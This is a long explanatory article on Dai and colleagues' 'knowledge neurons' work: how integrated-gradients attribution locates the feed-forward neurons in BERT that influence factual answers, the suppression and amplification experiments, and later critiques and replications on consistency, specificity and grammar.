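# Knowledge neurons: Dai et al. (2022) on where language models store facts

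## The claim and the idea of feed-forward layers as memories

Knowledge neurons are units inside a language model that are hypothesized to express particular facts. BERT, a language model from Google, can complete the sentence "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of the nearly 37,000 neurons in the version of BERT they studied express that fact. On their account, these neurons become active when a sentence calls for Ireland's capital, setting them to zero makes "Dublin" less likely, and editing the weights attached to them can update or erase the fact. The paper came out as a preprint in April 2021 and, in revised form, at the ACL conference in 2022.

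Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. This makes it easy to test the model with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Dai and colleagues followed a test that Petroni and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It represents a relational fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A cloze prompt is a sentence that states the fact but leaves the tail entity blank, and the model is said to know the fact if it gives the right word a high probability. That probability describes the model as a whole, but Dai and colleagues wanted to find where inside the model the answer comes from.

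BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update one vector (a list of numbers) for every word position. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so the position of the blank can receive information from "capital" and "Ireland". The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each position separately. Its first linear layer and a nonlinear function turn the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, the activations, and its second linear layer turns those back into a vector of the original length. Each activation is the output of one neuron. In BERT-base, the version Dai and colleagues studied, the position vector has 768 numbers and each FFN has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864 neurons across 12 layers. They examined these neurons only at the position of the blank.

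### Why a feed-forward network looks like a memory

Leaving out bias terms and a scaling factor, the formulas for an attention head and for an FFN are

$$\text{Self-Att}(X) = \text{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,V$$

$$\text{FFN}(H) = \text{gelu}(HW_1)\,W_2$$

In attention, each position has a query vector, a row of Q. The head takes the dot product of this query with the key vector of every position, softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the value vectors under those weights. The feed-forward formula has the same form, with H in place of the queries, W₁ in place of the keys, W₂ in place of the values, and a different function in place of softmax. Each neuron's key and value together make up one slot. The key is the column of W₁ that holds the neuron's input weights, and the value is the matching row of W₂, which the neuron adds to the output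 in proportion to its activation.

Attention and FFNs differ in two ways. Attention uses softmax, which gives the keys a fixed total weight, so a larger weight on one key leaves less for the others. An FFN uses GELU, which acts on each neuron separately, leaving large positive inputs almost unchanged and reducing negative ones to near zero, so any number of neurons can be active together. Attention also computes its keys and values from the current text, while those of an FFN are fixed after training. If a transformer has a place for long-term knowledge, these fixed weights are the obvious candidate.

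A toy case shows the mechanics. Take a position vector of only two numbers, h = (1, 2), and an FFN with two neurons. Their keys are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), and their values are (3, 1) and (−1, 2). The dot products of h with the keys are 2 and 0.5, which gelu turns into activations of about 1.95 and 0.35. The output is

1.95 × (3, 1) + 0.35 × (−1, 2) ≈ (5.5, 2.6).

Suppose a large first number favours "Dublin" and a large second number favours "Belfast". The output favours "Dublin", almost entirely because of one neuron. Setting that neuron's activation to zero changes the output to about (−0.35, 0.7), which favours "Belfast".

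Any two-layer network has this form, whatever it has learned, so the algebra allows the word "memory" but is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from what real keys respond to and what real values add. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined both in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They compared the FFN with an earlier design called a neural memory, which adds a softmax, and credited others with noticing the similarity. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia text. Unlike BERT, it read from left to right and predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

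To study the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then searched these for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow; for example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns depended more on meaning, and a neuron in the top layer responded to passages about television shows. Three examples in 25 is a lenient threshold, and the average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests that a neuron may have more than one function.

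To read the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, which produced a ranking of the whole vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the next token in the text that most activated the same neuron's key. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is small but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. Among the 100 values with the most concentrated predictions, 97 were in the upper layers, and 46 agreed with at least one of their key's top 50 examples. So some slots in the upper layers link a pattern in the text to a likely continuation, though most show no such link on this strict test.

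The same experiments are also evidence against picturing the FFN as a lookup table with one entry per answer. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68 percent of cases, the sum of the layer's values gave a top prediction that none of the values gave individually.

### From text patterns to facts

Dai and colleagues applied the key-value view of feed-forward network (FFN) layers to facts. They hypothesized that FFN memory slots store factual knowledge and that the corresponding neurons express it. They also introduced a procedure for finding these neurons, based on integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the right answer.

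Getting from Geva and colleagues' results to this hypothesis takes two further steps. One is the claim that a slot holds part of a fact, whereas the earlier work had found text patterns. A neuron can respond to a relation without holding any particular instance of it. For example, a neuron in layer 10 of Geva and colleagues' model responded to a "part of" relation, and its top examples included a woman named to a team, a man in an Indian delegation, and *Toy Story* among the top films on a list. Similarly, one neuron could fire on "the capital of" and favour the names of capitals, including Dublin and Baku, while another fires on "Ireland" and favours Irish things, including Dublin and Guinness. Together they would make "Dublin" the top prediction. Switching off either one would make "Dublin" less probable, even though neither slot contains the link between Ireland and its capital.

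The other step is to treat the single neuron as the right unit to look for. Geva and colleagues had studied neurons one at a time, but a fact might be stored in a pattern across hundreds of neurons, none of which means much alone.

"Knowledge neuron" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, the neurons *influence* the fact's expression, so changing their activations changes the probability of "Dublin". The capital neuron and the Ireland neuron would both qualify. In a stronger sense, the neurons *store* the fact, meaning that their weights contain the connection between Ireland, capital and Dublin. In the strongest sense, the fact is stored *only there*, so removing these neurons removes it from the model. Reliably editing a fact requires something like the second sense, and erasing one requires something like the third.

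The April 2021 preprint shifted between these readings. Its abstract called the activation of knowledge neurons "highly correlated" with the expression of their facts, which fits mere influence. Dai and colleagues later made a claim about storage, describing the neurons left after filtering as those "where the fact is located". They also wrote that the neurons are "exclusive to their corresponding factual knowledge". This would mean that the neurons serve no other fact, but it leaves open whether the fact is also stored elsewhere. The abstract of the final version refers to "preliminary studies" and replaces "highly correlated" with "positively correlated". This softer wording fits the weakest reading best, though the paper kept the hypothesis itself.

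### Is a single neuron a sensible unit?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the claim when the preprint appeared. He argued in 2021 that even if FFNs did work by looking things up, there was no clear reason for one neuron to correspond to one lookup. Almost every fact is irrelevant to almost every sentence, so a neuron reserved for Ireland's capital would be inactive nearly all the time. A distributed code, in which each fact is a pattern over several neurons and each neuron takes part in many facts, would use the same neurons far more efficiently. Christiano thought the one-neuron scheme would, if anything, be harder to learn in training. For a sense of scale, one BERT-base layer has 3,072 neurons, but there are about 3.7 trillion ways to choose four of them.

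Only a tiny part of that number is usable, because patterns that share neurons interfere with each other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little of this kind of packing among FFN neurons, mainly because of interference (MLP is another name for the FFN). She expects it instead in the vectors that pass from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater. Both arguments are about what an efficient network should do, but they reach opposite conclusions.

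In the preprint, Dai and colleagues listed four knowledge neurons for (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku) and three for (Kurt Schwertsik, place of birth, Vienna). Neuron 1122 in layer 10 is on both lists, so it isn't specific to Baku. A general association with city names would explain the overlap.

For some years most interpretability researchers favored the distributed view. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then studied those features instead of the neurons.

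Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders give more interpretable units than feed-forward neurons. They evaluated both on five language models with SAEBench, a set of tests made for sparse autoencoders. On sparse probing, which measures how well a few units can detect a concept such as sentiment, the autoencoder scored 0.879 and the neurons 0.876 in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.846 and 0.827. Neurons did better on a test for concepts that split needlessly over several features. However, a Llama model with random weights scored 0.837 on sparse probing, so the probing scores are weak evidence of how meaningful the units are. The results remove a reason for preferring autoencoders, but they don't show that neurons are good units.

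Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) later found more direct evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an FFN with sparse features. Many of these features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the copies made up 6 to 37 percent of the features, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 percent of feature activations. This probably explains why Ye and colleagues, who counted features rather than activations, had found that most transcoder features have no counterpart among the neurons. The copies were also the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

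Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as uniform in meaning as those of a transcoder feature, but its wider range of activations mixed several meanings. More important for facts, neurons did badly on very specific concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching unit for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. Transcoder features passed for 75.6 percent of the phrases, and neurons for almost none. The link between Ireland and Dublin is about as specific as a two-word phrase, so if neurons in ordinary models don't specialise that far, a neuron devoted to one fact would be unusual.

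Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most optimistic account of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones, though he warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job. He thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons expanding to cover related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He also reports that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so a small network has one neuron for cars where a larger one has several for different cars.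 If the same holds for text, a model as small as BERT-base should be much more likely to have neurons for capitals or for Ireland than for Dublin as the capital of Ireland.

In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to predict each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything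 involved in predicting a token, including grammar, so they don't estimate how many neurons a fact needs. They do show that many other neurons contribute to a prediction besides any handful that a researcher picks out.

Two studies examine how neurons contribute to recalling facts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that carry out a step shared by many facts, such as going from a city to its state. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to a model's output as well as by what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which stood for concepts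 related to the fact.

This supports only part of Christiano's objection. On this evidence, he was right that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, so facts are unlikely, as a general rule, to be stored only in a handful of them. But it does not follow that the individual neurons are meaningless. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A search for the knowledge neurons of either fact could well find this neuron, since it contributes to both answers, but it holds a name rather than either fact.

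## Finding the neurons by attribution

To find the knowledge neurons for a fact, Dai and colleagues gave every neuron an attribution score for its contribution to the right answer. They used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes, and the method adds it up as the activation goes from a baseline of zero to its actual value. Activation alone is a poor guide because a neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer. The gradient at the actual value is a better guide, but it only describes the effect of small changes around that value.

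### The attribution score

Take one prompt and one neuron. Let P(w) be the probability that BERT gives the right answer if the neuron has activation w, and let w̄ be the activation it actually has on this prompt. The attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and multiplying it by w̄ turns it into a change in probability. Computing the integral exactly is impractical for a network like BERT, so Dai and colleagues averaged the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points:

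$$\text{Attr}(w)\approx\frac{\bar{w}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{20}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

Suppose P(w) = 0.30 + 0.05w² and the neuron's activation is 2. The gradient is 0.1w, which rises from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1, so the exact score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.20. The gradient at the 20 points 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2 averages 0.105, which gives a score of 0.21. This is slightly too high because the gradient is rising and each point lies at the upper end of its step. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at its final value would give 2 × 0.2 = 0.40, twice the exact score.

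The exact score also equals P(2) − P(0), or 0.50 − 0.30. This holds for any P, because the formula varies only one neuron, and integrating a gradient between two points gives the difference between the function's values there. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that their method also gives a variable a score equal to the difference in output when only that variable differs from the baseline. As written, the formula therefore gives the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone.

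The right answers became less likely when Dai and colleagues later zeroed the neurons they had found, partly because of how they had chosen them. Christiano suspected that the attribution method was just a slightly noisy way to find neurons whose removal does damage, and that any reasonable search would have worked just as well.

Following the formula literally is also a slow way to get that number. Zeroing each neuron in turn takes 36,864 runs of the model per prompt, whereas computing 20 gradients for each neuron takes about 737,000. A fact with nine prompts would need 6.6 million gradients, yet Dai and colleagues reported an average of 13.3 seconds for such a fact. Half a million gradients a second is implausible for the V100 graphics processors they used, which suggests that they took a shortcut. They may have scaled all the activations in a layer together, since a single run then gives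 the gradient for every neuron in the layer. In that case the scores would add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and a neuron's own score could differ from the effect of zeroing it alone. For example, if P = 0.30 + 0.05w₁w₂ and both activations are 2, zeroing either neuron lowers P by 0.20, but scaling them together gives each a score of 0.10.

### From scores to a short list

A neuron with a high score on one prompt may have little to do with the fact, since it may respond to the grammar or to a particular word. Dai and colleagues assumed that differently worded prompts for the same fact would share the neurons that express the fact and differ in the others. Their procedure has four steps:

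1. Collect several differently worded prompts for the fact.
2. For each prompt, compute the attribution score of every neuron.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Across all the prompts, keep the neurons that appear on more than a certain share of these lists.

Dai et al. adjusted the share in the last step for each relation, starting at 70 percent and moving up or down by 5 points at a time until the relation's facts had an average of two to five neurons.

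The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written templates for each relation, such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations that had at least four templates. Filling in the head entities gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact.

This filter removes neurons that depend on the wording. But all the prompts for a fact share the same head entity, relation and answer, so a neuron that favours city names in general would pass, as would one that favours anything Irish. Prompts that share only part of the fact could expose such neurons. The developers of *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of the method, had negative examples of this kind on their to-do list, which would use the same wording to express a different fact. Their sample prompts for Paris as the capital of France also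 illustrate the problem, because one is about the location of the Eiffel Tower and shares only the answer with the others.

Researchers still use the attribution method. Veloso and Schütze (2026) used it in *GKnow* to look for neurons behind gendered predictions. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) combined it with a similar filter in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* to look for neurons that help a model recognise social bias.

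### How many neurons, and how specific

Dai and colleagues found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, most of them in the top layers of BERT. Since they tuned the filter to leave between two and five, the small number is partly a result of that choice and is not evidence that BERT uses only a few neurons for a fact. The threshold can also keep the number small, because it is set at 0.2 times the highest score. Suppose the top neuron for a prompt scores 0.01 and 200 others score 0.001 each. The threshold is then 0.002, so all 200 drop out, even though together they may matter far more than the one that stays.

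The concentration in the top layers agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that values in the upper layers have the clearest links to the next word. It may also arise because attribution measures a neuron's effect on the answer, and neurons near the output act on the word scores more directly. They can therefore have a large effect even if earlier layers retrieved the answer.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation as its score, then counted the neurons that pairs of facts shared.

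| Average number of neurons | Attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Attribution clearly picks more specific neurons than the baseline does, but the baseline is weak. It ignores the right answer, so it tends to pick neurons that are active on almost any prompt. Even with attribution, two facts with the same relation share about 30 percent of their neurons, as we'd expect if some belong to the relation or to the kind of answer it calls for. The near absence of overlap between relations also fits this reading, because a neuron for capitals shouldn't affect a question about who makes a product. The averages also combine pairs of facts that have the same answer, such as the continents of two Asian countries, with pairs that don't, so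 they can't distinguish neurons for an answer from neurons for a fact.

The final version of the paper lists only two neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland. One of them, neuron 1122 in layer 10, is the neuron that Baku and Vienna shared in the preprint. The average of 0.09 doesn't show such overlaps between capitals and birthplaces because it also covers many pairs of relations whose answers have nothing in common.

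In a different model, the scores were much less specific. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method to 20 prompts in layer 11 of a language model that, unlike BERT, is not bidirectional. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 were among 27 "routing neurons", which the study describes as controlling the flow of information without holding the facts, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Comparing paraphrases wouldn't filter out such neurons, since they appear for nearly every prompt. But they can't be common on the lists for BERT, because facts with different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average.

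### The test on web text

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to their facts in ordinary text. For each fact, they used Bing to collect up to ten texts that contained both the head and the tail entity, such as Ireland and Dublin, and up to ten that only had to contain the head entity. They blanked out the tail entity in the first group and a random word in the second. They also tested randomly chosen prompts. The fact's neurons had a mean activation of 0.485 on the texts with both entities, 0.019 on those collected for the head entity alone and −0.018 on the random prompts. The baseline's neurons had similar means across the three groups, at 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

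This shows that the neurons do more than respond to a name like "Ireland". But the groups also differ in the kind of word missing. A blank in place of "Dublin" usually stands for a place name, while a random word from a text about Ireland is often a word like "the" or "was". Neurons that activate whenever the missing word is a city name could produce much of the gap between the groups. A better control would blank out a different city in a text about Ireland, or the capital in a text about France.

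The example prompts have the same weakness. For three facts, Dai and colleagues listed which web texts containing both entities activated the neurons most and least. For Dublin, the top two texts both described it as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with activations of 6.36 and 5.77. The bottom two were travel writing, at 1.27 and −0.30. For Cao Yunding, a footballer born in Shanghai, the top texts gave his place of birth and the bottom ones named his club, Shanghai Shenhua. For Kuwait's location in Asia, one of the bottom texts was about a company called Noor Asia. In the club and company examples, the missing word is part of an organisation's name, so filling it in no longer means naming a place.

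Christiano objected to a similar example in the preprint, about Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan. The texts that activated the neurons most in that example also contained the word "capital". He argued that if researchers pick a neuron because it responds to prompts that combine Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital", removing one of the three should lower its activation whether or not it is a knowledge neuron. A neuron that responded only to "capital" could have produced the same ranking in the Dublin example, since every text in it mentioned Ireland and Dublin.

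### Whether paraphrases lead to the same neurons

If a fact has its own neurons, different ways of asking for it should lead to the same ones. Dai and colleagues built this assumption into their filter, which keeps only the neurons on which the prompts agree. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested the assumption on 27,610 ParaRel facts. They used three models that predict text from left to right: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they found the neurons for every paraphrase separately and computed a consistency score:

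$$\text{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two paraphrases}}{\text{number of neurons found for at least one paraphrase}}$$

If three paraphrases give the neurons {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}, only one of the five distinct neurons, a, recurs, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. To test whether inconsistency matters, they also set the FFN weights for one wording's neurons to zero and measured how often the model then failed on that wording and on the paraphrases.

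| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts inconsistent by Dai and colleagues' scores | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Facts inconsistent by all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Inconsistent facts: failures on the same wording | 50% | 36% | 34% |
| Inconsistent facts: failures on paraphrases | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Consistent facts: failures on the same wording | 55% | 33% | 28% |
| Consistent facts: failures on paraphrases | 47% | 34% | 30% |

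All three methods are forms of integrated gradients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. With a cut-off calculated from the data instead of fixed at 0.1, they agreed on 53, 70 and 70 percent of facts. Model size doesn't explain the differences between the models, since the two LLaMA models are almost the same size.

The consistency score is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because it also falls when each paraphrase adds neurons of its own. If nine paraphrases share four neurons and each has five more that no other paraphrase has, the score is 4/49, or about 0.08. The fact then counts as inconsistent even though the same four neurons appear for every paraphrase. Dai and colleagues added the filter because they expected the unfiltered lists to contain stray neurons.

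The erasure results are harder to dismiss. If the inconsistent facts had a stable core, erasing the neurons for one wording would have removed it too, and the model should have failed on the paraphrases about as often as on the original. That is roughly what happened with the consistent facts. With the inconsistent ones, LLaMA3-8b failed on 34 percent of the original wordings but only 4 percent of the paraphrases.

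Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for all paraphrases of an inconsistent fact at once. This raised the failure rate on paraphrases to between 40 and 60 percent, but it also badly damaged the models' other abilities. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, roughly doubled in LLaMA3-8b and tripled in GPT-2. In LLaMA3-8b, only 50 percent of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, compared with 90 percent after erasing the neurons for one wording.

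They concluded that for such facts the neurons depend on the query, and that attention selects which ones respond to it. In one example, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to different neurons for the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus (answer "mayor"), but to similar ones for Suleiman I (answer "Shah"). Weakening the strongest attention scores for a query also lowered the activations of its neurons, while the neurons for its paraphrases and randomly chosen neurons changed little. Some effect of this kind is bound to occur in a transformer, because the FFNs process attention's output. It doesn't show that the model stores the fact separately for each wording, because different wordings could reach the same stored information through different neurons.

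Chen and colleagues also found evidence that the neurons don't belong only to the query. They devised a selection rule that favours neurons with high scores across all the paraphrases and penalises those whose scores vary. When they erased the neurons it picked for inconsistent facts, the models failed on 30 to 40 percent of the paraphrases, while perplexity rose by only 6 to 10 percent. So even these facts depend partly on neurons that matter across wordings, the kind that Dai and colleagues' filter is meant to select, although the models still answered most of the paraphrases correctly without them.

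## Switching the neurons off and turning them up

To test whether the knowledge neurons affect BERT's answers, Dai and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. Suppressing all of a fact's neurons by setting their activations to zero lowered this probability by 29.03 percent on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17 percent. The neurons from the activation baseline, which are just very active ones, had little effect. Zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47 percent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 percent.

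These percentages are relative changes. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, a fall of 29.03 percent leaves about 0.355, and "Dublin" stays the top prediction unless another word now has a higher probability. Doubling the neurons' activations would raise it from 0.50 to about 0.656. The averages also count every fact equally, even if the correct answer started with a very low probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200 percent, while no fall can exceed 100 percent, so a few such facts could account for much of the average rise.

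### The preprint's figures and Christiano's objections

The preprint reported larger effects, a fall of 37.03 percent and a rise of 46.42 percent. It also had more neurons per fact, an average of 5.99 compared with 4.13, which may explain part of the difference. As a control, Dai and colleagues made the same changes to the neurons while BERT answered a prompt about an unrelated fact. The right answer to that prompt became only 0.39 percent less likely after suppression and 0.15 percent less likely after doubling. On this basis, they called the neurons "exclusive" to their facts.

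Christiano accepted that the neurons matter more for their own fact than for a typical prompt. If losing any six neurons ruined BERT's answers, its answers about unrelated facts would have got much worse too. But he pointed out that the correct answer kept most of its probability, so BERT still had a good deal of information about the fact without these neurons. Even a much larger drop wouldn't show where the fact is stored, because removing a part can break a process even if that part holds none of the information.

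Christiano also thought that 0.39 percent was larger than it looked. Six neurons are about 0.016 percent of BERT's total. If each removal of six neurons made the right answers to other facts 0.39 percent less likely, removing a tenth of all neurons would make them about 11 times less likely (Christiano's own estimate was 50 times). He expected removing random neurons to do less harm, because BERT's training used dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of a network's units so that it learns to work without them. The comparison with dropout is loose, since BERT applies it to the output of each FFN and not to the neurons inside. A control with randomly chosen neurons would have shown whether removing them does less harm to other facts.

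Christiano thought the results of turning the neurons up slightly weakened the case for knowledge neurons. Any neuron with a large gradient on a prompt will tend to make the right answer more likely as its activation grows. If the neurons were retrieving a stored fact, there would be less reason to expect turning them up beyond their normal level to help so much.

The control also can't distinguish neurons for a single fact from neurons for its relation, because a neuron for capitals in general would also appear specific to Ireland's capital. A better test would be to suppress the neurons for Dublin and then ask the model for the capital of France.

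A later study found much less selectivity, even when the comparison was with unrelated facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to a multilingual version of BERT. They divided the average change in probability for the targeted facts by the average change for randomly chosen facts of a different type, then added the ratios for suppression and amplification. The total was 3.9 in English and 5.6 in Chinese, so the targeted facts changed only two or three times as much as the others. The figures in Dai and colleagues' preprint imply a ratio of about 95 for suppression alone. This gap is very large, though the models differ and the measures may too.

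### Selecting for an effect and then finding it

The experiment is also partly circular. A neuron's exact attribution score is how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues chose neurons by their attribution scores and then showed that zeroing them lowers this probability, so some fall was almost guaranteed.

The size of the fall, 29 percent, is evidence that some neurons have far more influence than others. If BERT spread each fact evenly over thousands of neurons, switching off even the four most influential would hardly matter. This supports the weakest reading of "knowledge neuron", that the neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they store the fact.

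The activation baseline doesn't help to decide whether the neurons store the fact or only influence the answer, because it selects neurons without regard to the answer. A more demanding comparison would suppress neurons that favour "Dublin" in a different context, such as a sentence about where James Joyce was born. If this lowered the probability of "Dublin" in a prompt about Ireland's capital as much as suppressing the knowledge neurons does, the effect would be tied to the word rather than the fact.

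Choosing neurons with some prompts and testing them on others also reduces the circularity. The erasure tests on GPT-2 and the LLaMA models did this by choosing neurons with one wording of a fact and testing them with another. The damage carried over to the second wording for some facts, but mostly did not for the rest.

### Whether backups explain what survives

Defenders of knowledge neurons can reply that a fact survives suppression because the model has backups. Chen and colleagues looked for sets of neurons that back each other up, which they called degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different parts that can do the same job. Suppressing only some of the neurons in such a set makes little difference, but suppressing all of them makes the right answer much less likely. The model would then need at least one of them to be active.

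The number of possible sets doubles with every additional neuron, so the researchers searched only for pairs. From a fact's knowledge neurons, they kept those that lowered the probability by no more than a small threshold when suppressed alone. They then suppressed every pair of these neurons and kept the pairs that lowered the probability by more than a large threshold. They found such pairs in the multilingual models m-BERT and m-GPT, but also in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs aren't just separate copies of a fact for different languages.

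If facts have backups, zeroing one neuron at a time underestimates what each can do. But these pairs can't explain why about 71 percent of the probability remained when Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's whole list of knowledge neurons at once, because both members of a pair are on that list. Backups could explain it only if they were outside the list. That is possible, since a neuron that matters only when another is missing would get a low attribution score, but pairs within the list are not evidence for it.

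The pairs can also hold different information. Suppose a model is choosing only between "Dublin" and "Belfast", and it scores "Dublin" 6 points higher before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A neuron for capitals supplies 3 of those points and a neuron for Ireland the other 3.

| Neurons suppressed | Lead of "Dublin" | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Either one | 3 | 0.953 |
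| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

Switching off either neuron alone lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.05, while switching off both lowers it by almost 0.50, so the pair counts as degenerate with suitable thresholds. But the neurons respond to different things, and neither contains the link between Ireland and Dublin. The pattern appears because a model that assigns a very high probability to its answer can lose some support for it without much change in that probability.

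Chen and colleagues also used the pairs to detect false statements. For each type of fact, they used some of the questions to find the neurons, then judged statements from the remaining questions true if the neurons' average activation was high enough. In BERT, this gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.535, compared with 0.460 when the model judged the statements directly. The test questions were about other facts of the same type, so any signal the neurons carried must have been shared across facts of that type.

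### The same search applied to grammar

The search is meant to find neurons that store facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what it finds when there is no fact to look for, by applying it to English grammar. They used sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", with BERT filling in "those" or "that". For each combination of determiner and noun, they made 1,000 prompts with different surrounding text and ran the search with the same thresholds as Dai and colleagues.

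The search identified one neuron in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another, in layer 10, for most combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with the plural words. Like the neurons for facts, the grammar neurons were in BERT's top layers. By Niu and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localised as facts.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that had not been used in the search. It made most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but is also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

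Despite these shifts, suppression rarely changed which word BERT preferred. In the worst case, the share of sentences in which BERT favoured the grammatical word fell from 100 to 94.8 percent. In three other sets of sentences, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

Niu and colleagues argue from this, and from tests of edited models, that FFNs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. On their account, neurons like these make certain words more likely in certain contexts, while the final output depends on the rest of the model. The grammar results show that the search can return a short list of neurons even when no fact is involved. But they don't rule out that other neurons store facts, and whether a reliable pattern of word use counts as knowledge depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge.

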